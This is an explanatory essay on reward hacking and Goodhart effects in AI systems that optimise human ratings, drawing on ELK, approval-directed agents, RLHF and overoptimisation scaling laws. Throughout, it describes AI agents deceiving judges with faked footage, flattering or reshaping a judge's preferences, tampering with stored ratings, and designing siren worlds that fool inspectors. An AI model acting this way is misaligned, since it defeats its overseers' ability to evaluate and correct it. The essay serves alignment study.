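# How an AI agent can manipulate the human judgements that define its utility function

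## How a person's judgement of plans becomes an agent's utility function

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. In the standard formal model, a utility function defines that goal. The function assigns a number to each option or outcome, and the agent takes the option with the highest number, or the highest expected number if it is unsure of the results. In a video game, the score can serve as this number. Tasks such as answering emails or running a business have no built-in score, so designers of AI systems have turned to people. A person, called the judge, forms an opinion of what the agent proposes or does. A number, called the rating, records or predicts that opinion, and the agent acts to make the rating high.

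The judge, the judge's opinion and the number that records it are all parts of the world the agent acts on. The agent can raise the rating by finding better plans, but it may also raise it by describing a bad plan flatteringly, changing what the judge likes, or changing the stored number.

### Why designers rely on human judgement

Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), attribute the shortage of usable utility functions to users having only an implicit understanding of the task. Users can often recognise a good result without being able to write down what makes it good. A hastily written formula tends to leave something out, and a capable agent may find the omission. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. Other programs have exploited bugs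 in the simulators that scored them. Both are surprising ways to get a high score, and telling them apart requires some understanding of what the user wanted.

Leike and colleagues rest their case for human feedback on what they label as two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data. The second is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour, so people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. They admit that checking a bare yes-or-no answer may be no easier than working it out, but a user who also demands an explanation usually finds the explanation easier to check than to write. By "easier" they mean something like less labour or fewer insights. This makes the second assumption weaker than it may sound, because a judgement can be easy to make and still be wrong, and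 an agent that searches for highly rated plans will sometimes find plans that the judge overrates.

The true value of a plan is how good it is by the standard that the rating was supposed to capture, and a proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in its place. In a school, the true value might be how well pupils understand chemistry, and the proxy their exam marks. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it measured once people optimise it as a target. For example, when teachers drill past papers, marks can rise without pupils understanding any more chemistry. Researchers have used a statistic called the Inception score to grade computer-generated images, and Leike and colleagues cite it as a poor proxy that yields degenerate results when a system optimises it directly. A human rating is also a proxy. It is usually better than a hand-written formula, which is why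 people use it, but it still differs from the true value.

### One plan, from proposal to choice

The SmartVault, an imaginary security system from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), illustrates the steps between a plan and its rating. It is a building that protects a diamond with so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot operate them, so an AI operates them for her. Suppose a burglar is nearby and the AI is considering a long sequence of movements by doors, locks and mechanical arms.

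The sequence is one of a great many candidates that the AI generates. Estimates contain errors, so the more plans a search compares, the more likely it is that the top-ranked plan won because of an error in its favour.

A learned predictor then takes the camera footage so far and the candidate sequence, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the sequence. The system shows the owner this predicted footage, in which the diamond is on its pedestal, because she can follow the footage but could not follow the movements themselves.

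A plan can mislead the owner at this point. The sequence may have replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. The prediction that the camera will show a diamond is then accurate, but the owner is still deceived. A longer-range version of this problem is the siren world, a whole future that looks irresistible to the judge but is bad in ways the judge does not see.

The owner's opinion of the plan depends on her as well as on the footage she watches. An agent that deals with her over months could flatter her, wear her down, or shift her tastes until she welcomes what she would once have refused. Changing her raises the plan's score only if the agent uses the opinion she will hold afterwards, rather than her present one.

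Her opinion then becomes a number. She cannot watch every predicted film, so the designers train a model on the evaluations she does make to predict the rest. The model can be wrong about films unlike any she has seen. The number is also stored in computer memory, where a plan might change it directly. Wireheading means getting a high reward or rating by controlling the process that produces it, without doing what it was meant to reward. For example, a delivery robot that earns a point for every parcel in its log is wireheading if it logs parcels it hasn't delivered.

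Last, the AI carries out the plan with the highest score. This choice depends only on the scores, not on the diamond itself. If an honest plan scores 0.95 and a plan with a convincing fake scores 0.97, the AI installs the fake.

Christiano and colleagues think it is worthwhile to add more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other, and to use more attentive evaluators. But they don't rely on these precautions, because sufficiently sophisticated plans may still defeat them. The approach is also somewhat unstable, since the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

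### An idealised judge of whole worlds

The SmartVault's judge is an ordinary person with blind spots. One response is to replace her with a judge who has few or no blind spots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this family of proposals indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines it as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

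Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, part of a collection of Paul Christiano's writing on AI control, puts the idea into symbols. For any possible world w,

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection,

and the agent should take the action a that makes E[U(w) | do(a)] as large as possible, that is, the expected goodness of the world if it does a. The judge is hypothetical, because nobody ever completes the reflection. What the judge rates is an outcome on the largest scale, an entire possible world.

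Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the vague idea of "idealised reflection" precise. He did not consider the result an adequate solution, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his short introduction on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that adopts whatever values a human emulation (a working simulation of a particular brain) eventually decides on in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources. The AI would not need to run this simulation, which would take far too much computation. It would only need well-founded beliefs about the outcome. Christiano argued that an AI that can reason as well as people can would know to avoid torturing humans, since people can already tell that the emulated person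 would condemn it.

One commenter doubted that this follows. If the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain scan, a short code from which nobody can in practice recover the original, it would still identify the same person. People could still predict that she would condemn torture, but the AI could not work that out from the definition. Someone replied that the AI could borrow the predictive models that humans already have of one another, or simply ask. The commenter was not persuaded, because the AI must be able to form a model of a human before it can borrow one, and nobody knows how to state formally what a question about "torture" means. The objection seems right at least in that a precise definition of the judge gives an agent nothing to act on until the agent has evidence about what the judge thinks.

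Another objection in the thread suggests that an AI could manipulate even a hypothetical judge. A simulated person with unlimited computing power can reason about the AI that is waiting for her verdict. Her verdict might then depend on how the AI is disposed to behave, which would give the AI a reason to favour dispositions that lead her to an undemanding verdict. A respondent proposed that the simulated process should take no input from the AI and output its result blindly. Another participant answered that the people inside the simulation would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they would control it. Commenters also worried that the judge might go astray without the AI's influence, by growing resentful or becoming absorbed in pleasures she had created for herself. Christiano conceded that someone who discovered that she was in a hypothetical situation might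 change her mind about how much people in hypotheticals matter.

### Arthur and Hugh

Much of the strain in that proposal comes from having the judge rate entire worlds. To do it well she might have to become a very different person. *Indirect decision theory* keeps the reflection and changes what she rates:

U′(a) = how good I would judge the action a to be after an idealised process of reflection.

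Arbital describes actions as "close to home". The reflection also has less to accomplish, because it only needs to be as wise as the AI it guides. If the AI cannot foresee a good consequence of an action, a judge's appreciation of that consequence does not change what the AI does.

The best-known form of the idea is Christiano's approval-directed agent. He calls the agent Arthur and the judge Hugh. For each available action a, Arthur estimates E[R(a)], where R(a) is the rating Hugh would give the action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate.

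Hugh is a real person, but the judgement is hypothetical, because in most cases he never makes it. In one version, R(a) is the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give a single action a if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Hugh should consider where an action leads, but Arthur does not score the outcomes himself. If Arthur plays chess, he plays the moves that Hugh would think good on reflection, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano accepts that, under this design, the quality of Arthur's decisions cannot exceed the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's.

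Because the rule uses an expected rating, the choice of rating scale matters a good deal. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Crossing is the best action unless the bridge is going to collapse, so its expected rating is 0.99, a detour's is 0.01, and Arthur drives onto the bridge. Now suppose Hugh rates actions by how much is at stake, with 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0 for crossing one that collapses, and 0.995 for the detour in either case. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but this is now lower than the detour's, so Arthur takes the detour. Hugh wants the same thing in both cases and only his rating scale has changed, so an agent of this kind can behave recklessly without any manipulation.

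Christiano also argues that Arthur, who acts on a prediction of Hugh's judgement, has no motive to interfere with the judgement itself. Whether this is true depends on how Arthur learns what R is.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning is a method of training in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the reward comes from people's opinions. People cannot judge every attempt, because reinforcement learning may need weeks of continuous play to master a single Atari game. A second system, the reward model, is therefore trained to predict human ratings, and its predictions are used in their place.

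In the set-up of Leike and colleagues, the user watches records of the agent's behaviour and gives feedback. The feedback trains a reward model, which sends rewards to the agent. These steps all run at the same time, so the user keeps giving feedback while the agent learns. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. This spares the user the hard problem of credit assignment. For example, she can say that a game of Go went well and leave the algorithm to work out which moves won it.

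With language models the feedback is often a comparison. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better. A common way to turn such choices into numbers is to assume that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward model's score, and to adjust r until it fits the choices that people made. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that about 88 people in 100 would choose A.

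In RLHF, a person rates the agent's behaviour while the designers collect feedback, but a model of that person supplies the ratings for most of the training. Both rate behaviour after it is finished, such as a complete answer or a whole game, whereas Arthur consults his estimate of Hugh before he acts.

Designers usually subtract a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reward, to discourage the model from moving far from its starting point to get a high score. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If P(x) is the probability of output x after training and Q(x) the probability before, it is the sum over all x of P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]. Suppose a model began its replies with "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, and training raised "yes" to nine times in ten. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.37. It would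 be zero if nothing had changed.

The SmartVault's difficulty carries over to RLHF. According to an answer in the question-and-answer thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and Xu wrote their report, hopes to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. The answer calls this "just RLHF" if the overseers know everything the model knows. ARC worries about the cases where the model has worked out something about an action's consequences that its judges have not.

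### Being trained by ratings and aiming at them

Each time the SmartVault or Arthur acts, it predicts how its options would be rated and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. In RLHF, the ratings instead adjust the system's internal parameters during training, and afterwards the system typically acts without consulting a reward model. Its aims, if it has any, are whatever training happened to instil.

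Two students can learn different goals from years of having their essays marked by the same teachers. One comes to care about clear argument and writes that way even when nobody is marking, while the other keeps notes on what each examiner rewards. Their work may look identical on an ordinary essay, but if an examiner left the mark book open on the desk, the second student might change the marks and the first would have no reason to.

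For some failures the distinction hardly matters. According to the answer in the ARC thread, the same difficulty arises whether one trains a system on people's opinions of its actions or trains an evaluator and then searches for actions that it scores highly. If the owner cannot tell a fake diamond from a real one, the search will select the fake and the training will reinforce it, even if the agent has no desire to deceive her. The distinction matters more when the failure requires a system to go out of its way to edit the score or make its judge more pliable. A system that searches for the highest future rating has a reason to do these things as soon as it can foresee that they would work, whereas a system that was only trained on ratings has that reason only if the training made ratings its goal. Researchers disagree about how often that happens.

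## Why the highest-rated plan tends to be overrated

Suppose the SmartVault's owner is attentive, her ratings are right on average, and nobody has designed any of the plans to fool her. The plan she rates highest will still usually be worse than she thinks, because she is picking the highest of many imperfect estimates.

### The optimizer's curse

Write a plan's rating as

R = V + E,

where V is the plan's true value and E is the judge's error. Let the errors average zero over all plans, so that the judge is no more generous than she is harsh. Picking the plan with the highest R favours plans with a high V, but it also favours plans with a high E. The winner's error is therefore positive on average, even though the average error across all the plans is zero.

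This is the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the EA Forum, quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. The further apart the options' true values are, the smaller the expected disappointment, a pattern that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some faulty simulation figures in 2007.

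Now let V and E be independent standard normal variables. Each follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one, and neither carries any information about the other. For normal variables with a mean of zero, the average true value of a plan rated r is

r × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Both variances are one here, so on average half of any rating is error. The best-rated of 100 plans has a rating of about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8. The best-rated of a million has a rating of about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. A judge who made no errors would have found plans worth about 2.5 and 4.9 in the same two searches, so the errors are costly. But the larger search still finds the better plan, and someone who cares only about true value should keep searching.

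The problem is worse when the owner understands some plans less well than others. Suppose she rates ten plain plans and ten elaborate ones. Each plain plan is worth 10, and she can judge it to within about one point. Each elaborate plan is worth nothing, and her errors in judging it have a standard deviation of 20. An elaborate plan gets the highest rating about 96 times in 100, so the search in effect favours the plans she is worst at judging.

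Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the name *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of this effect and Goodhart's law. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives his formulation, in which an agent that neutrally optimises a proxy seeks out places where the proxy exceeds the true value. "Neutrally" means that the agent aims for high ratings without any wish to exploit the judge's mistakes, but some high ratings result from those mistakes.

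### One faulty rating in a million

In the normal example, more searching always helps. That result depends on how the errors are distributed, and a small change is enough to reverse it. Suppose everything is the same except that one plan in a million gets the top rating, say 10, whatever its true value. For instance, an accidental quirk might make the reward model give full marks to any film with a certain flicker in it. The faulty plans are otherwise ordinary, with an average true value of zero. An ordinary plan practically never reaches a rating of 10, so a search that includes a faulty plan will choose it.

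| Plans searched | Chance of meeting a faulty plan | Average true value of the winner without the fault | Average true value of the winner with the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 3.7 | 0.0 |

The true value of the highest-rated plan peaks when the agent searches roughly 50,000 plans, and then falls. When the agent searches ten million, its chosen plan has a perfect rating, but the agent does no better than if it had picked a plan at random. If the faulty plans tended to be harmful, it would do worse than random.

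Ordinary testing would probably not reveal this. An inspector who checks 1,000 plans at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a faulty one, and the ratings across all plans are almost exactly as accurate as before. A system that is safe with a weak search can therefore be useless with a strong one.

### Four ways for a rating to lose its meaning

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can break the link between a measure and a goal.

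The normal example is a case of regressional Goodhart, where selecting for the measure also selects for noise. If a teacher marks a thousand essays with small random errors, the top mark will go to an essay that is good and that she also marked generously. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four variants of Goodhart's law, because it affects every inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection leads to extreme cases in which the usual relationship between rating and value no longer holds. Suppose a reward model has learned from plans with up to twenty safety checks, and the plans with more checks were better. It may then give its highest score to a plan with ten thousand checks, under which the vault never opens. Here the model has learned too simple a rule from too narrow a range of cases. In other cases the rule is right within its range, but the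 world behaves differently beyond it, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives a toy example in which the rating is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, each equally likely, and the true value equals the rating, except that a rating of 1,000 means a value of zero. The correlation between the two is about 0.99, but an agent that finds the highest rating gets a value of zero.

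In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. Careful planners tend to list the risks of their plans, so a judge may reasonably give higher ratings to plans that include such a list. If the designers then require every plan to include one, ratings go up but the plans are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant also put a teacher who alters the marks in this category, since she changes the measure without changing what the pupils know.

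Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. Suppose a contractor submits plans to the vault's AI and wants to hide a commission for itself in the winning plan. It can do this without influencing the owner, by putting the commission into the plans she is likely to overrate, because she is more likely to choose those. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the judge's rating is V + X, where X is her error, and the contractor favours plans with a high A × X, where A is its gain. If X averages zero, A × X is uncorrelated with A across all plans. But the judge mostly selects plans with a positive X, and among those, plans with a higher A × X tend to have a higher A.

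*Robust Delegation*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. If that is right, a system's success with noisy ratings is very little evidence of how it will cope with a stronger search.

### Why the largest errors matter most

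The normal example and the faulty-rating example differ only in their most extreme errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved theorems about this difference. They also start from a measure that equals the goal plus an error, and for most of their results they assume that the error is independent of the goal. They then study how the goal changes as one selects a smaller and smaller top fraction by the measure.

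The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, the part far from the centre. Under a standard bell curve, an error above 6 is more than a million times rarer than an error above 3. A power law has a much heavier tail. If the density of errors falls as the fifth power of their size, an error above 6 is only 16 times rarer than one above 3.

When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, stronger selection keeps improving the goal, although the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates slowly shrinks to zero. When the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the goal improves up to a point and then stays level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless but harmless. With the same goal distribution and power-law errors, they find a strong Goodhart's law,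 where the goal first improves, then gets worse, and ends at the level of a randomly chosen candidate.

The decline occurs because, among plans already rated highly, a higher rating is a sign of a worse plan. With the fifth-power errors, a plan worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 to be rated above 10, and a plan worth 0 needs an error of at least 10. Power-law errors that large exceed the required minimum by an average amount proportional to it, here a third. Among plans rated above 10, those worth 1 therefore have an average rating of 13.0, and the worthless ones 13.3.

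Even when ratings correlate closely with true values, choosing only the highest-rated plans can do harm. If true values are spread evenly and errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule implies that with a correlation of 0.99 one should not select more narrowly than the top 14 per cent, and that safely choosing the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. If true values also have a heavy tail, the harm can start much later, in one of their examples only at about the top one in four million. And if the tail of the true values is heavier than that of the errors, a very high rating is excellent evidence of a very good plan.

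El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers had underestimated how much users' tastes would follow what they had already seen. Across 100,000 possible settings, the designers' test score had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Yet the setting with the best test score had a true satisfaction score of 986, compared with about 56,500 for the best available setting. They rightly say that this toy model is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that an ordinary modelling mistake can cause a large failure.

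It seems more realistic to assume that the errors depend on the goal, since a judge may well find harmful plans harder to evaluate than harmless ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the judge's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail for worse plans. Optimising the measure then makes the goal worse without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption more generally. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still rises without limit. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, where large errors attach mostly to plans of low value, the goal falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Predicting the effect of optimisation therefore requires knowing which plans the large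 errors belong to, as well as how heavy the tail is.

None of these theorems establishes which kind of error human judges make, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 1 bounds the errors but doesn't remove the problem. The one-in-a-million fault works just as well on a bounded scale, as long as bad plans reach the top score more easily than good ones do.

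### What the rating leaves out

The judge may also overlook things that matter, rather than just misjudge them as in the cases so far. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a list of attributes, each of which a person would like more of. The agent's goal includes only some of these attributes, and limited resources prevent the agent from increasing every attribute indefinitely.

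Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and the designers tell the agent only about revenue and engagement. For illustration, suppose these two start at 2 each and the other two at 6 each, for a total of 16. The agent can first use spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each, which brings the total to about 19.5. After that, it has to take resources from diversity and well-being. The total peaks at 20 when all four are at 5, but the agent continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The agent's own score is then at its highest, while the total has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

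In this version the loss stops there, because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions the person becomes worse off without limit, whichever attributes the designers leave out. The agent must pursue a fixed goal as far as it can. Large enough changes to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, as is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns or takes more and more resources to increase. And at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh everything else. This last condition matters a lot, because leaving out the guards' safety might ruin the vault's owner, while leaving out the colour of its doors would not.

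The goal in this model is fixed, but a human judge can notice that something has gone wrong and change her ratings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that a person who updates the agent's goal often enough can keep benefiting from the agent. Updating helps with losses she can see, but an attribute that never appears in the predicted footage stays out of her rating however often she revises it.

Telling the agent more about the designer's preferences might solve the problem, but it could take a lot of information. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much of this information a reward must contain to be safe, assuming that the agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome.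 The second is one divided by the highest probability that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed at. The second factor arises because the designer cannot know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so she has to identify enough safe ones that the agent can achieve one of them whatever happens. If the first factor is about 2 bits and the agent could achieve any given outcome at most one time in a million, the reward needs at least about two million bits.

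The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a very strong assumption, and reward models are useful largely because it is false. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a value. They argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the designer's problem, but they still assume that learning the value of one group gives no information about the others. They also show that under mild conditions a limited amount of optimisation, even of a poor reward, is better than none. This matches the table above, where a search of 50,000 plans did better than a small search or an enormous one.

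### Measurements on trained reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human opinions would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of the human judge, and called it the gold model. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and recorded how the gold model scored the answers.

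They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. With gold reward starting at zero, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

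The coefficients α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero shows that true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then checked its predictions on up to 60,000.

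Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly improved on chance. Gao and colleagues also optimised two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. They had expected the larger one to over-optimise sooner, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Two models are too few to show that more capable systems are no more dangerous in this respect.

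If the errors had been independent and normal, the gold reward would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, and mentioned that in other experiments they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that are. Their gold model also lacks human weaknesses, so the experiment leaves out the further error that arises when a person prefers an answer that only appears to be right.

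Some later methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used the preferences of GPT-4, another language model, as the stand-in for true reward. They found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so we can be less confident in the exact formula than in the rise and fall of true reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still treats over-optimisation as an unsolved problem of training on proxies.

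The newest measurement concerns how much human feedback can buy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. In their theory, which treats answers as draws from a bell curve, the achievable gain grows roughly as

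√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, permission to move further from the original model adds nothing, and beyond that point there is a risk of over-optimising.

The experiments agreed well with the predicted dependence on M. Without noise in the judge's choices, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward between proxies. A plain logarithm did nearly as well, and slightly better in some of the noisy tests, but both far outperformed any formula in which gains grow in proportion to the data. If every comparison is relevant to the question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by only a little over a third. Aouad and colleagues measured each proxy at its best point, so their law describes the height of the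 peak but not how steeply the reward falls afterwards. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Can the agent correct for its own optimism?

Anyone who knows about the optimizer's curse can allow for it. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler's paper does this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method combines each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes how good options generally are. Extreme estimates then move towards typical values, and less reliable estimates move further.

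In the normal example, the correction is to halve every rating. The highest-rated of 100 plans then has a corrected rating of about 1.8, which is what it is worth on average, so the agent no longer expects too much of it. But halving the ratings doesn't change their order, so the agent picks the same plan as before.

When errors differ between plans, correcting for them can also improve the choice. An agent that knows how badly the owner judges elaborate plans will discount those ratings heavily and choose a simple plan. *Robust Delegation* gives a more extreme example, in which true values follow a standard bell curve and each measurement is 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A reading of 9 then almost certainly means a true value of −1, and a reading of −8 a true value of 2. The agent can infer the true values almost perfectly and will correctly prefer the option with the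 lower reading.

A general result from Aouad and colleagues also supports the reply. They show in their model that if the proxy is the exact Bayesian average of the true reward given the data, the expected rating of whatever an agent selects equals its expected true value, however hard the agent searches. Over-optimisation in their sense therefore cannot occur. The ceiling on gains remains, because the correction adds no information beyond the comparisons people made.

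All of this assumes that the prior is right. In the one-in-a-million example, an agent whose prior includes the fault will recognise a rating of 10 as almost certainly faulty, since fewer than one in a trillion ordinary plans reach it. It will estimate the plan's value at about zero and choose the runner-up. If nobody thought of the fault beforehand and the prior contains only normal errors, the same calculation will halve the 10, and the agent will expect a value of 5 and choose the faulty plan.

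*Robust Delegation* raises two objections along these lines. Exact Bayesian estimates are often impossible to compute, and they deserve trust only if the prior includes a good enough description of the real world. Demski and Garrabrant particularly doubt that a prior can anticipate the flaws in proposals that a search has optimised to look good under that same prior. The correction replaces the raw rating with a better one, but the agent then searches for plans that score highly on the new rating. For a human judge, a complete correction would have to describe everything that can lead her to think well of a bad plan, and a powerful enough search will tend to select a plan that exploits something the description omits.

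## Plans that win approval by misleading the judge

Most of the errors so far were accidents, such as noise in a judgement, a quirk in a reward model, or an attribute that nobody thought to mention. A judge can also overrate a plan because it misleads her. The vault's owner still wants the real diamond to be safe, and her standards haven't changed, but footage of a well-made fake meets them.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

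In one thought experiment, an AI designs entire futures and submits them to human inspectors, along with the steps that would bring each one about. If the inspectors approve a future, the AI carries out its steps exactly. The AI is malicious, though nobody knows it, and its constraints let it do harm only through its choice of which futures to submit.

The inspectors judge each future by their inspection criteria. These include their values, but also their first impressions, the ways they follow those up, the measures they use to summarise detail, and any tricks for finding out what is really going on. The argument starts from the claim that these criteria are much simpler than a whole future. Suppose an inspector can ask 1,000 yes-or-no questions and can choose each one based on the earlier answers. She can receive at most 2^1,000 different sequences of answers. If a description of a future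 takes a million bits, which is very little for a world, there are 2^1,000,000 possible futures, and on average at least 2^999,000 of them share each sequence. The answers therefore leave almost everything about a future undetermined, though this doesn't prove that a terrible future shares the best sequence of answers.

The malicious AI uses that freedom to design a siren world. Wherever the inspectors look, they find something attractive, and each doubt they raise leads them to a reassuring detail. The suffering is at a level of complexity that they never reach. (If the future also altered their idea of what is good while they studied it, the AI would be changing its judges as well as misleading them.)

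A siren world is a possible future even if no malicious AI designs it. The AI designer served only to show that such futures exist. A search through all possible futures will therefore include siren worlds, and it will select one if that future best meets the criteria, even if nobody designed the search program to deceive. Christiano's formalisation of indirect normativity, in which an idealised judge evaluates whole worlds, seems to require this kind of search, and it inspired the idea of the siren world.

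A future can also be bad without hiding any deliberate harm. In a marketing world, all time and resources go into impressing the inspectors, and whatever they don't look at may be in a terrible state. The inspectors would probably still rate this world above a good future, where people have little reason to keep demonstrating their happiness to a hypothetical observer and spend their time on other things.

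### Do good worlds outnumber siren worlds?

One plausible reply is that there should be far fewer siren worlds than good ones, because a siren world has to contain both the harm and the machinery that conceals it. But their rarity matters less than one might expect, because the search doesn't pick worlds at random.

Suppose the search covers a billion good worlds and only a thousand siren worlds. The ratings of the good worlds follow a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 3, and every siren world is rated 99. If the AI picks at random among the worlds rated above 80, the chance of a siren world is about one in 500,000. If it picks the highest-rated world, it picks a siren world about nine times in ten, because the best good world is usually rated only about 98.

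The reply is stronger when ratings tie. If the scale stops at 100 and many worlds of both kinds reach it, an AI that breaks the tie at random will probably pick a good world, provided that good worlds also outnumber siren worlds at that score.

Marketing worlds are harder to dismiss by counting, since they need no hidden horrors. Suppose one hospital spends its whole budget on patients, and another with the same budget spends it all on whatever the inspectors look at. The second will do better in the inspection unless treating patients well is the cheapest way to satisfy the inspectors. The argument therefore depends on how many resources it takes to fake a result compared with achieving it. An honest design may well be the cheapest way to build a bridge that can carry a test load. But nobody can examine the next thousand years of a civilisation in detail, so making them look good is likely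 to take far fewer resources than making them good.

The argument also assumes that the search space is rich enough to contain siren worlds and that the search is thorough enough to reach them. A thousand futures picked at random would almost certainly include no siren worlds, but probably nothing very good either. Some proposals therefore restrict the search or accept a plan that is good enough. Existing systems compare answers or plans that a trained model has produced, not complete futures, and an extremely deceptive plan may never appear among them. But a plan that is slightly better at appealing to the judge than at doing its job is much easier to find, so the marketing world is the more useful warning for real systems.

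### Why extra checks become part of the target

If the AI keeps looking until a plan passes every check, the checks added as a precaution become part of what its search optimises for. Suppose the owner has a program summarise each plan, runs automated tests on the best ones, and looks over the winner herself. The AI is then searching for plans that produce a good summary, pass the tests and look good to her.

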